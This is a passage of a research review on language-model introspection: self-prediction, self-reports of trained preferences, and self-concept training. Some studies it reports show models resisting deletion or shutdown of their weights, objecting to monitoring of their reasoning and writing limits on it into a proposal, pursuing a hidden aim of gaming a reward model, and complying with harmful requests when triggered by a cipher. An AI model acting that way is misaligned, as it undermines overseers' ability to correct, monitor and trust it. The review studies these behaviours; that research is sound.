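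Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token the model had given probability p. For all 19 models, the average surprisal of the next few tokens after a replacement was higher than in an undisturbed answer. The size of the rise did not predict which models would comment. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, with a rise a third as large, did so in 46%.

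Cetoli describes this as a gap between what a model registers and what it says. But a stray "canoe" would make the following words harder to predict in anybody's text, so the rise in surprisal is not evidence that a model knows its own words have changed. Expecting the right explanation from a model that has no reason to suspect interference is also unfair. A person who found a nonsense word in their own email would assume they had mistyped it. The models' explanations are false, but reasonable guesses for a reader who sees only the text.

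Larger models do not seem much more likely to mention, without being asked, that a turn was replaced. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on conversations in which they had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Several could identify the replacement when asked, but only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned it when told just to continue.

### Is this access to an intention?

Lindsey's injection experiment is the best reason to think that a model can sometimes draw on more than the text. The two conversations contained the same sentence, the same "bread" and the same question, so a reader would have no basis for calling the word an accident in one and intended in the other. Claude's answer changed because its internal activity had changed. The answer therefore meets the requirement of privileged access and is at least partly grounded.

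However, a model can use this comparison only to judge whether a word is the kind of thing it was inclined to say, while the experimenter asks whether it actually said the word. The two answers usually agree, but they can differ when random sampling picks a token that the model considered unlikely. Shkolnikov found that this sometimes happened even when the model clearly favored the true answer to a question. A model that checked such an answer against its earlier inclination would wrongly disown it, and would also wrongly accept an inserted answer that matched its inclination. People can remember what they intended on a particular occasion, such as meaning to say "tea" this time although they usually say "coffee". These experiments don't show models keeping track of their intentions in this way, and Shkolnikov's argument implies that they can't do so for a choice that only sampling would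 settle.

For questions about goals, an inclination may be what matters. If a developer wants to know whether an answer reflects what a model generally favors, checking the answer against the state that produced it is sensible, and better than rereading the answer. This check would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who want the model to represent its own state as a state. Lindsey suggests that attention heads, small components that compare one token's activity with another's, may perform the check by comparing the written word with the predicted one. Such a component could signal a mismatch without representing anything about intentions.

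The model's explanations deserve less trust than its judgments about whether it meant a word. When the injection led Claude to accept "bread", its claim to have meant the word reflected something in its earlier activity. But its account of how the word had come to mind didn't reflect that activity, because the word was there only through an experimenter's intervention.

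## Can a model predict its own answers better than an outsider can?

A model that judges an inserted word or a falsely attributed choice can base its judgment on some text. Researchers can remove that text by asking the model to predict an answer it hasn't given yet. A correct prediction by itself is weak evidence of introspection, because an outsider might make the same one. Anyone can predict that a model will answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2, and someone who has read thousands of its answers could predict many of the less obvious ones. The prediction is evidence of privileged access only if the model is more accurate than an outsider who has the same record of its past answers.

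In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on the same examples of how one of them behaves, then had both predict how that model would behave in new cases. If the model's predictions about itself came only from the examples, the other model, the outsider, should do about as well, or better if it is more capable.

### The second letter of an unwritten answer

Each test starts with an ordinary prompt, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". The researchers recorded the model's answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it received that prompt. If the recorded answer was "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical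 wording and simply reply to the prompt. Other properties included whether a number would be even, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guesses the most common reply to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior from six datasets and tested it on the same kinds of property in six other datasets. The outsiders trained on the same number and mix of examples.

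| Model whose answers are predicted | By itself, before training | By itself, after training | By a trained outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself, so a difference in ability can't explain both gaps. A shortage of examples doesn't explain them either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was an exception, predicting itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than the outside model did.

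Trained models also became better at estimating how likely their answers were, even though their training examples showed only the likeliest answer to each prompt and not its probability. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model should give "a" that probability. On a test of this kind, training on its own behavior cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training for cross-prediction cut it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

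Binder and colleagues then tested whether changing a model's behavior would change its predictions too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved a prediction. On new prompts where this had changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The difference was largest for ethical choices such as the wealth-seeking one, at 76.0% and 24.0%. They call this evidence indirect because it assumes that another model trained on the same answers would not have changed in the same way. Still, a model that was only repeating facts it had learned about itself should have kept predicting its old behavior.

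### Computing the answer and reading off a property

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", a model's earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", as they would when completing the sentence. Later layers might then extract the second letter, "u". The researchers did not look inside a model to check.

Self-simulation would explain why predictions followed the changed behavior, since the altered weights would also produce the simulated answer. It would explain the calibration too, if the model simulates a spread of possible answers. Even after training, models did no better than guessing the most common reply when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. These failures also fit self-simulation, because a model can't run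 through a whole review internally before producing its first token.

Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to pressure. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o, trained on the same data, predicted Llama's switches with 76.5% accuracy. To simulate this, Llama would have to work out its answer and then its reply to the challenge before writing anything. Training on self-prediction helped on a closely related task in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, but it did not consistently help on the other tasks or clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

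A model that simulates itself has privileged access to its answer, but not necessarily to its reasons. For example, one test question is whether a company should charge customers for software updates. A model could internally settle on "Let's do it!", classify that as the wealth-seeking option, and correctly report that it would choose it. This process gives the model no information about why it prefers that option or whether it would favor money in other situations. Singh and colleagues therefore do not count the result as introspection in their stronger sense.

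Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made the same comparison using questions that come closer to asking about a model's reasons. They looked for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They turned such findings into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behavior, then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. For both models, the outsider predicted the effects of the edits as well as the model itself did.

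### Judging sentences

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used no fine-tuning at all. They started from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which gives a direct measure of its preference between two sentences that differ in one word:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favored one answer. If its judgments draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

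The researchers made this comparison across 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, using the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest. They also accounted for how similar any two models were, because a model is most similar to itself, so its judgments would fit its own probabilities best even if it had no special access to them. The strictest test therefore compares a model with a nearly identical model that has the same design and training but started from different random numbers.

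The models judged grammar quite well, but their judgments correlated only weakly (at most 0.25) with any model's probabilities, including their own. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched a very similar model's. The correlation was significantly lower only for the least related models, by 0.03. When the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, the remaining difference slightly favored other models. They also found no advantage for the model itself in a second experiment, where models chose between two words to continue a text. The texts ranged from Wikipedia articles to random strings of words, where no answer is correct and a model's own leanings should matter most.

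This is a more careful control for similarity than Binder and colleagues used, but its questions were about English, not about the model itself. A model that answers "Which sentence is better English?" from everything it has learned about grammar is doing what the user asked, even if its probabilities favor the other sentence. Linguists treat people's judgments of this kind as introspective evidence about their knowledge of language, and the experiment is a good reason not to treat a model's judgments that way. It leaves open whether a model could report its own probabilities if asked about them. The near-twins were also all OLMo-2 models that had not been trained as assistants, so they may be unlikely to have self-knowledge.

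### Temperature and computing cost

Comsa and Shanahan's temperature test asks a model to judge the temperature at which it wrote a sentence. Song and colleagues tested whether having written the sentence helps. They took sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures and compared three judges: the model that had just written the sentence, the same model reading the prompt and sentence as somebody else's, and a different model reading the same text. None of them did better than chance, so having written the sentence gave the model no advantage.

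We should expect a negative result here, because temperature acts on the network's scores after the last layer has computed them, so no activation records the setting. The model could infer the temperature only from its effects, such as words in its output to which it had assigned low probability. This makes the experiment a poor test of privileged access, though it does show how easily a guess based on the text can seem introspective.

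Under Song and colleagues' criterion, a model introspects only if it can report on itself more accurately than any outsider who uses no more computation. The temperature test doesn't meet this criterion, because an outsider can also prompt the model and inspect the sentence. A model would meet it if it could report something that an outsider could discover only by analyzing the network with much more computation.

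Taken literally, this criterion also rules out most of Binder and colleagues' result. An outsider who wants the second letter of Llama's answer can ask Llama the question and read the answer. This takes no more computation than asking Llama for a prediction, and at temperature 0 it is right nearly every time, whereas Llama's predictions are right about half the time. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would be simpler. Yet Song and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access, which seems to assume that the outsider isn't allowed to run the model. Self-prediction would meet the criterion more convincingly if a model could predict the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning without working through it.

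### Predicting without training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than an outsider can, along with three other skills. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, uses no fine-tuning and forbids written reasoning while the model makes its prediction. In one task, the model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give. In another, it reads a text it wrote and picks the prompt that led to it from several paraphrases. In a third, it writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word. In the last, it reads 196 moral dilemmas on which other models disagreed and predicts what it would decide if it reasoned step by step.

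On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues conclude that frontier models have privileged access to how they behave. But unlike the outside models in Binder and colleagues' study, the outsiders here had not learned from examples of the target's behavior. The advantage could come from stored self-knowledge, or from each model being more similar to itself than to other models. The clue-guessing task provides little evidence because every model scored above 90%.

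For the dilemmas, the researchers first let a model reason ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two actions (p). They also collected the model's prediction of where its reasoning would end up (p′) and its immediate answer to the dilemma (p*). They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 0.9 after reasoning. A prediction of 0.8 has a divergence of about 0.04 from that answer, and an immediate answer of 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.37. GPT 5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this to show that the model has access to where its reasoning will lead.

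A more ordinary explanation is that the request for a prediction may have made the model consider the dilemma better, as it might a person, without the model consulting anything about itself. The researchers' own analysis supports this. In another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that attention in a late layer was spread more widely over the text when the model predicted its reasoned choice than when it answered immediately. Copying the wider pattern into the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two. The researchers suggest that the wider attention produces a more careful and broader analysis of the dilemma.

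Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this without asking models for predictions. In his Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it answered in an earlier session and is told that its answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. It doesn't see the old answer, so it has to work out what it would have said to avoid repeating it. In a control version, the model is told that its answer was lost in transmission and asked to choose again.

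Many recent models changed their answers more often after the first message than after the second, but at best about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. A model could also change its answers by guessing at random, picking something implausible or adding noise to its choices. Ackerman found that none of these strategies explained how GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini performed on either of two sets of multiple-choice questions. So some models seem able to anticipate their answers, and act on that, without training on the task. This again fits self-simulation, since a model can compute its usual answer and then choose another.

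### Does a model know when it will be right?

Predicting whether an answer will be correct is harder to do by simulation, because the model has to judge the answer as well as produce it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about its own correctness that other models lack. They recorded the activity of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each read a question, before answering. They trained simple classifiers on that activity to predict whether a given model would be right. One classifier used the model's own activity, and others used another model's activity on the same question.

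On the full sets of questions, the outsiders' activity was generally about as useful as the model's own. The researchers suspected this was because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. So a sign that Gemma will get a question right is usually also a sign that Llama will, even if it reflects something only Gemma has.

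So Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than the outsider's did, by about 5% on their measure. On mathematical questions it had no advantage. This may be because models differ in which facts they have learned, while a sum's difficulty is mostly the same for any model. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew toward the later ones, which would make sense if it came from the model trying to retrieve a fact from its own weights.

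Here the researchers used classifiers to extract the private information, without any report from the models. Ackerman tested whether models use such information themselves by letting them either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Many models were somewhat more likely to choose to answer questions they had previously answered correctly, even after he adjusted for visible signs of difficulty. But the correlations never exceeded about 0.3, and the visible signs often influenced the decision at least as much.

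### Why the results differ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Much of the variation seems to depend on what the model has to predict.

| What the model predicts | Trained for it? | Does it beat the outsider? | Source |
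| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A letter of its answer, or the option it picks | Yes | Yes | Binder and colleagues |
| Whether it gives in to "Are you sure?" | Yes | No | Binder and colleagues |
| Whether editing a prompt changes its behavior | Yes | No | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Which sentence or word is better, checked against its probabilities | No | No | Song and colleagues |
| Its temperature | No | No | Song and colleagues |
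| Its words, prompts, clues and moral choices | No | Yes, but the outsider had no record | Naphade and colleagues |

Self-prediction has worked most clearly when the model can compute the answer in one pass and then inspect it. Giving in to pressure takes two turns, and the effect of an edit depends on the difference between two answers, so neither is easy to simulate. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models did have an advantage in describing their own internal features and the effects of removing part of the input. The planted hints used in such tests may be easier to assess in a single pass than arbitrary edits, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference.

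Larger models don't always predict their own answers better than an outsider can. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no advantage even when they looked only at their largest models. But size may still matter, since GPT-4o had a large advantage where GPT-3.5 had almost none, and Karvonen and colleagues' negative result comes from two models with about 8 billion parameters.

Training may matter more. Binder and colleagues' models could barely predict themselves until they had practiced, and the models in Ackerman's experiments that could predict themselves without practice had only a modest ability. Practice must have done more than give Binder's models the facts they needed, because the outsiders learned the same facts and did worse. It may have taught the models to treat a hypothetical question as a cue to compute their own answer. That would help a model predict itself far more than it would help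 an outsider, whose own answer is often different.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models explain other models better the more similar they are. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanation of an answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. But the other model always came from a different family, so the comparison doesn't show how much an explanation from a more similar model would have helped. The outside models that Binder and colleagues used weren't closely similar either, so a model nearly identical to Llama might have predicted Llama's answers almost as well as Llama did.

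This would not obviously count against privileged access. People can often guess what their identical twin will order in a restaurant by considering what they would order themselves. An excellent guess doesn't show that the twin lacks access to their own tastes, but it does suggest that both twins might make the prediction by choosing a meal and reporting the choice. Lindsey interprets the experiments on models similarly. On this interpretation, a model predicts itself best because it can use its own learned concepts, which it can do without explicit awareness of how it processes information.

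## Can a model describe a preference that training gave it but never named?

A model's goals are harder for it to report than its next answer. It can predict the answer by computing it and reading off a letter, but a goal is a tendency across many choices, so no single answer contains it. To test whether models know their own goals, researchers fine-tune a model on choices that reflect a new preference, then ask it to describe what it prefers.

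This design rules out three easy ways for the model to answer correctly. The preference is new and often arbitrary, so knowing how AI assistants generally behave doesn't help. The training examples contain choices but never describe them, so the model can't repeat a description from training. Researchers ask the question in a fresh conversation, so the model can't infer the preference by reading its past choices. The remaining explanations for a correct answer are direct readout and stored self-knowledge.

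### Risky bets, insecure code and a secret word

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the design in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to take the riskier of two options in various invented situations, without labeling either option as risky, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In an example that Lindsey quotes, such a model describes its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

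Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this experiment and two others from the same study on open-weight models. For the other two, they trained a model to write code with security flaws and a model to play Make Me Say, a game in which one player must steer the conversation so that the other says a secret word, but can't say it first or let the other guess it. Of the three experiments, the game is the closest to a hidden goal, since the model works toward an outcome over several turns.

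They trained each model in two ways. One used a large adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The other used a tiny adapter that changes one layer along a single direction.

| What training taught | Example question | Correct self-descriptions, large adapter | Correct self-descriptions, tiny adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take risky bets | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
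| Write insecure code | Is your code secure or insecure? | 82% | 85% |
| Make the user say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Make the user say "spring" | What is the dictionary definition of the word you want the user to say? | 68% | 56% |

Some of these questions offer only two answers, so a model could get them right by luck. But the answers depend on the particular training. When Bozoukov and colleagues took the change produced by risk training and applied it to the question about code, only 18% to 22% of answers described the code as insecure.

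Models are worse at reporting behavior that depends on a trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to choose safe options otherwise. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it was worse than both the untrained model and Betley's models at reporting that its behavior had a trigger.

### Five numbers that training never stated

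A model might arrive at a one-word description like "risk-seeking" from very little information. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for much more detail. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini make decisions on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or Thor choosing a refrigerator. For each character, random weights between −100 and 100 set how much each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, counted. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

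Suppose a character is buying a washing machine and has a weight of −0.8 on noise, −0.2 on price and +0.5 on capacity. On scales from 0 to 1, machine A scores 0.9 for noise, 0.1 for price and 0.6 for capacity. Machine B scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. Their values to the character are

A: (−0.8 × 0.9) + (−0.2 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.44

B: (−0.8 × 0.3) + (−0.2 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.20

The model should pick B, although A is cheaper and holds more. If asked about its weights, it should report that noise matters most. It couldn't learn this from one choice, because a character who cared only about noise would also pick B. The relative sizes of the weights become clear only over many choices.

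A model with no information about this character could still guess well, because most buyers dislike noise and high prices and want a large machine. A guess of −50, −90 and +40 would correlate at 0.71 with the true weights. Drawing the weights at random removes this advantage, because a character is then as likely to want a noisy machine as a quiet one.

After training, the weights implied by the models' choices closely followed the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models new pairs of options and asked them to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without picking an option. The stated weights correlated with the weights implied by the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10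 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the result.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that the researchers know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

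This practice also helped with preferences that the researchers had not trained in. They asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, so the models had to rely on whatever they already assumed about each character. The correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights their choices implied rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

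That transfer is encouraging but harder to interpret, because common sense could again help the model answer. A model's choice of cereal and its account of what Valjean cares about could both come from general knowledge about people, and practice may have taught the model to express that knowledge in numbers. Testing an outside model, as Binder and colleagues did, would have shown how much of the improvement required information that only the model itself has. It is also debatable whether these preferences are the model's own, since a model that decides as Macbeth may have learned something about Macbeth rather than about itself.

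### Training models to report hidden behavior

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained self-report on a much larger scale. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it describe its quirk. They wanted the adapter to also work on models with other behaviors, including models trained not to confess.

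The adapter worked moderately well. An AI investigator had ten guesses to name the concealed behavior in each of 56 models. It succeeded 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, described its trained behavior 77.3% of the time with an adapter. Without one, models of every size did so less than 10% of the time.

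That low rate makes the results on risk and insecure code look less general. The questions may explain part of the difference. Bozoukov and colleagues often named the topic, as in "Do you write secure or insecure code?", whereas Shenoy and colleagues asked broad questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. A model may have information about its behavior that it reports only when asked about the right topic, which isn't much help to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

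The adapter was less successful with goals. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model whose training gave it dozens of habits that all served one hidden aim. The aim was to get high scores from a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without the adapter, but it never stated the aim. The adapter was trained on models with a single behavior to report, which may be why it didn't connect the habits. Or the model may have learned the habits without representing any aim behind them.

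The adapter had similar trouble with triggers. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the adapter revealed the willingness to comply at least once, but it did not mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in the user's messages, which the models were never trained to write. Many other triggers also appear only in user messages, so a model may be able to describe a behavior but not what triggers it.

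### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson and colleagues used Plunkett's design on open-weight models so they could follow the preference through training and look for it inside the network. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights.

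Qwen made good choices while its descriptions were still poor, so it can't have been choosing by consulting a description it was able to give, such as "Prometheus hates noise".

This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Qwen models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, meaning they tended to get the weights backwards. Atkinson and colleagues can only speculate about why. In Gemma-4 31B, the reports either improved along with the choices or never became accurate.

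The delay also largely disappeared when Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning before answering. The model may have worked through some imaginary choices and summarized them, which would be self-inference from text it had just produced.

To find where the preference was stored, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter a few layers at a time. The later version of Qwen, which reported accurately, relied on layers five or six places earlier than those used by the version that didn't. To test whether the location mattered, they trained Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. It could not report accurately when training could change all 40 layers, but its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. When training could change only later layers, the reports were useless or backwards.

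Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has some mechanism for putting preferences into words, and that this mechanism can use only information that reaches it early enough. A preference stored in a late layer could still affect whether the model chooses "A" or "B", but it would arrive too late for the model to describe it.

If so, accurate reports should share internal causes with choices. The researchers tested this on 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character, but one was built on the early version of Qwen and the other on the later version. Both chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of a model's adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. On their scale, 1 means the patterns are the same and 0 means they have nothing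 in common. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

Because these scores are estimates, Atkinson and colleagues also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and had the model do the other task. The models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

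This is the best evidence so far that a model's report of a trained preference can be grounded, but it applies to groups of models and can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. The two groups' scores overlap, and a low score is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. All the models that reported accurately were also built on the later version of Qwen, so their higher similarity might partly reflect longer training. Within the early version alone, which reported some characters' preferences better than others, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

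### One cause or two?

Betley's group recognized that their models might be relying on stored self-knowledge. They wrote that a model's behavior and its reports might be "two different effects of the same training data" (quoted in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*). Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether their models were introspecting.

The LessWrong post gives a practical reason to care whether a model recalls stored facts about itself or reads out its preferences directly. Training can't supply a stored fact for every situation, so stored self-knowledge may fail in a new situation where a direct readout would still be right. Stored facts can also go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behavior changed the behavior it had learned to describe.

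A stored fact may also drive the model's choices. If "Prometheus hates noise" is stored in an early layer and feeds into both the decision and the report, then a model that recalls this fact is also reporting the cause of its decision. It matters whether the model has one copy of the preference or two, because with two copies, one can change without the other.

Wang, Engels and colleagues found evidence that a model's trained preference and its description of that preference have the same internal source. In Gemma 3 12B, an adapter trained on risky or safe choices added almost the same pattern to the model's activity whatever the model was reading, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding one fixed pattern without the adapter produced both the choices and the matching self-description. In a model trained to make safe choices, the pattern favored words like "cautious" and "lowering".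 The researchers suggest that the model already had a general concept of caution and that training strengthened it.

Lindsey thinks this result means that models' awareness of their tendencies is at least partly introspective. The result suggests a common cause, and adding a pattern while the model runs can't store a new fact in its weights. But a concept strengthened everywhere could affect the model's answers about anything. The model might call itself cautious for the same reason it would call a stranger cautious, which could be tested by asking it about a stranger.

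Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found instead that models' risk-taking and their self-reports have separate causes. They used nine methods to build patterns for risk-taking and added these patterns to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then measured how the models gambled in a card game and a game with a balloon that might burst, and how they answered personality and risk questionnaires.

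Patterns built from descriptions of people's personalities made the models describe themselves as risk-takers in 31 of 40 tests, but had no clear effect on their gambling in any of 40 gambling tests. Patterns built from the models' own choices changed their gambling in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on their questionnaire answers. The researchers then combined one pattern of each kind with opposite signs. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations made it call itself cautious while gambling more, or the reverse.

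These results may be compatible with those of Wang, Engels and colleagues. The choice patterns that Kocielnik and colleagues built were narrow, and kept only 7% of their effect when moved from one game to the other, so they may have captured how to play a card game rather than a preference for risk. Gemma had trained on many different situations, and a general concept of risk may be the simplest way to fit them all. If so, models should be best at reporting preferences that match a concept they already have and that training applied in many situations. That would not explain how Plunkett's models reported five random weights, since no existing concept combines a strong preference for low ceilings with indifference to natural light.

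Self-descriptions can also change back when the behavior does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on narrow data that makes models broadly harmful, and then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions did. These self-ratings are useful for spotting a harmful model, but they don't show whether the behavior and the self-description share a cause, because each round of training could have changed the behavior and separately updated a stored fact about it.

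### When the description comes first

In all these experiments, researchers trained a behavior and looked for a change in the model's description of itself. Several experiments from 2026 instead trained the description and looked for a change in behavior.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights, and others that they were the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues, from which the researchers had removed anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

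Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who wanted to end one of these things, and asked the model whether it approved. Versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process, but only 8 for those that identified with their goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the training made models more willing to give up things they did not identify with, so it didn't make them resist change in general. The versions that identified with their weights approved of being shut down in favor of an identical copy 74% of the time, but only 18% of the time when the replacement was an unrelated model.

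A model like this describes itself as its weights and also chooses to protect them. Its description matches its choices, but not because it discovered anything about itself. The models made these choices only in response to described scenarios, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what they would do if they could actually prevent a deletion.

*Consciousness Cluster* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it said that it was conscious and had feelings. The model then sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to people monitoring its reasoning, though neither appeared in the examples. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. It acted on these preferences only when prompted to, and it still helped with tasks that it said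 conflicted with them. Instructing the original model to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences even more, so the fine-tuning may have taught it a role.

The clearest change in behavior appears in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained ten open-weight models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves. The reactions almost never named the belief. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable.

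Wu, Li and colleagues also asked the models about other people, including one who had never appeared in training. Those judgments shifted by about as much as the models' judgments of themselves. As with the "caution" pattern, an apparent belief about the self may be a general outlook that affects how the model describes anyone.

Developers train commercial assistants on descriptions of their character as well as on examples of good behavior. As Hao and Ho note, the document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character says that Claude may have "some functional version of emotions or feelings". If an assistant's behavior matches its description of its values, the behavior may have shaped the description, the description may have shaped the behavior, or the developer may have taught both. Experiments that train a model only on choices avoid this ambiguity because their data contain no description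 that could have shaped the behavior.

<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: the researcher's notes record that a tool barred the Betley et al. paper and said not to look for it at another address, and they leave the decision on its use to you. I therefore used neither the ICLR copy (S10) nor the LessWrong copy of its abstract and introduction, and reported that study only through other papers. The figures in the first table are from Bozoukov et al.'s replication. Betley et al.'s own figures, including those on triggers, can be added if you clear the source. -->

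## Can a model detect its own internal states directly?

Experiments on trained preferences can't fully distinguish direct readout from stored self-knowledge. Concept injection avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. The experimenter also knows the right answer, which is rarely true when a model describes its own motives.

### Planting a word

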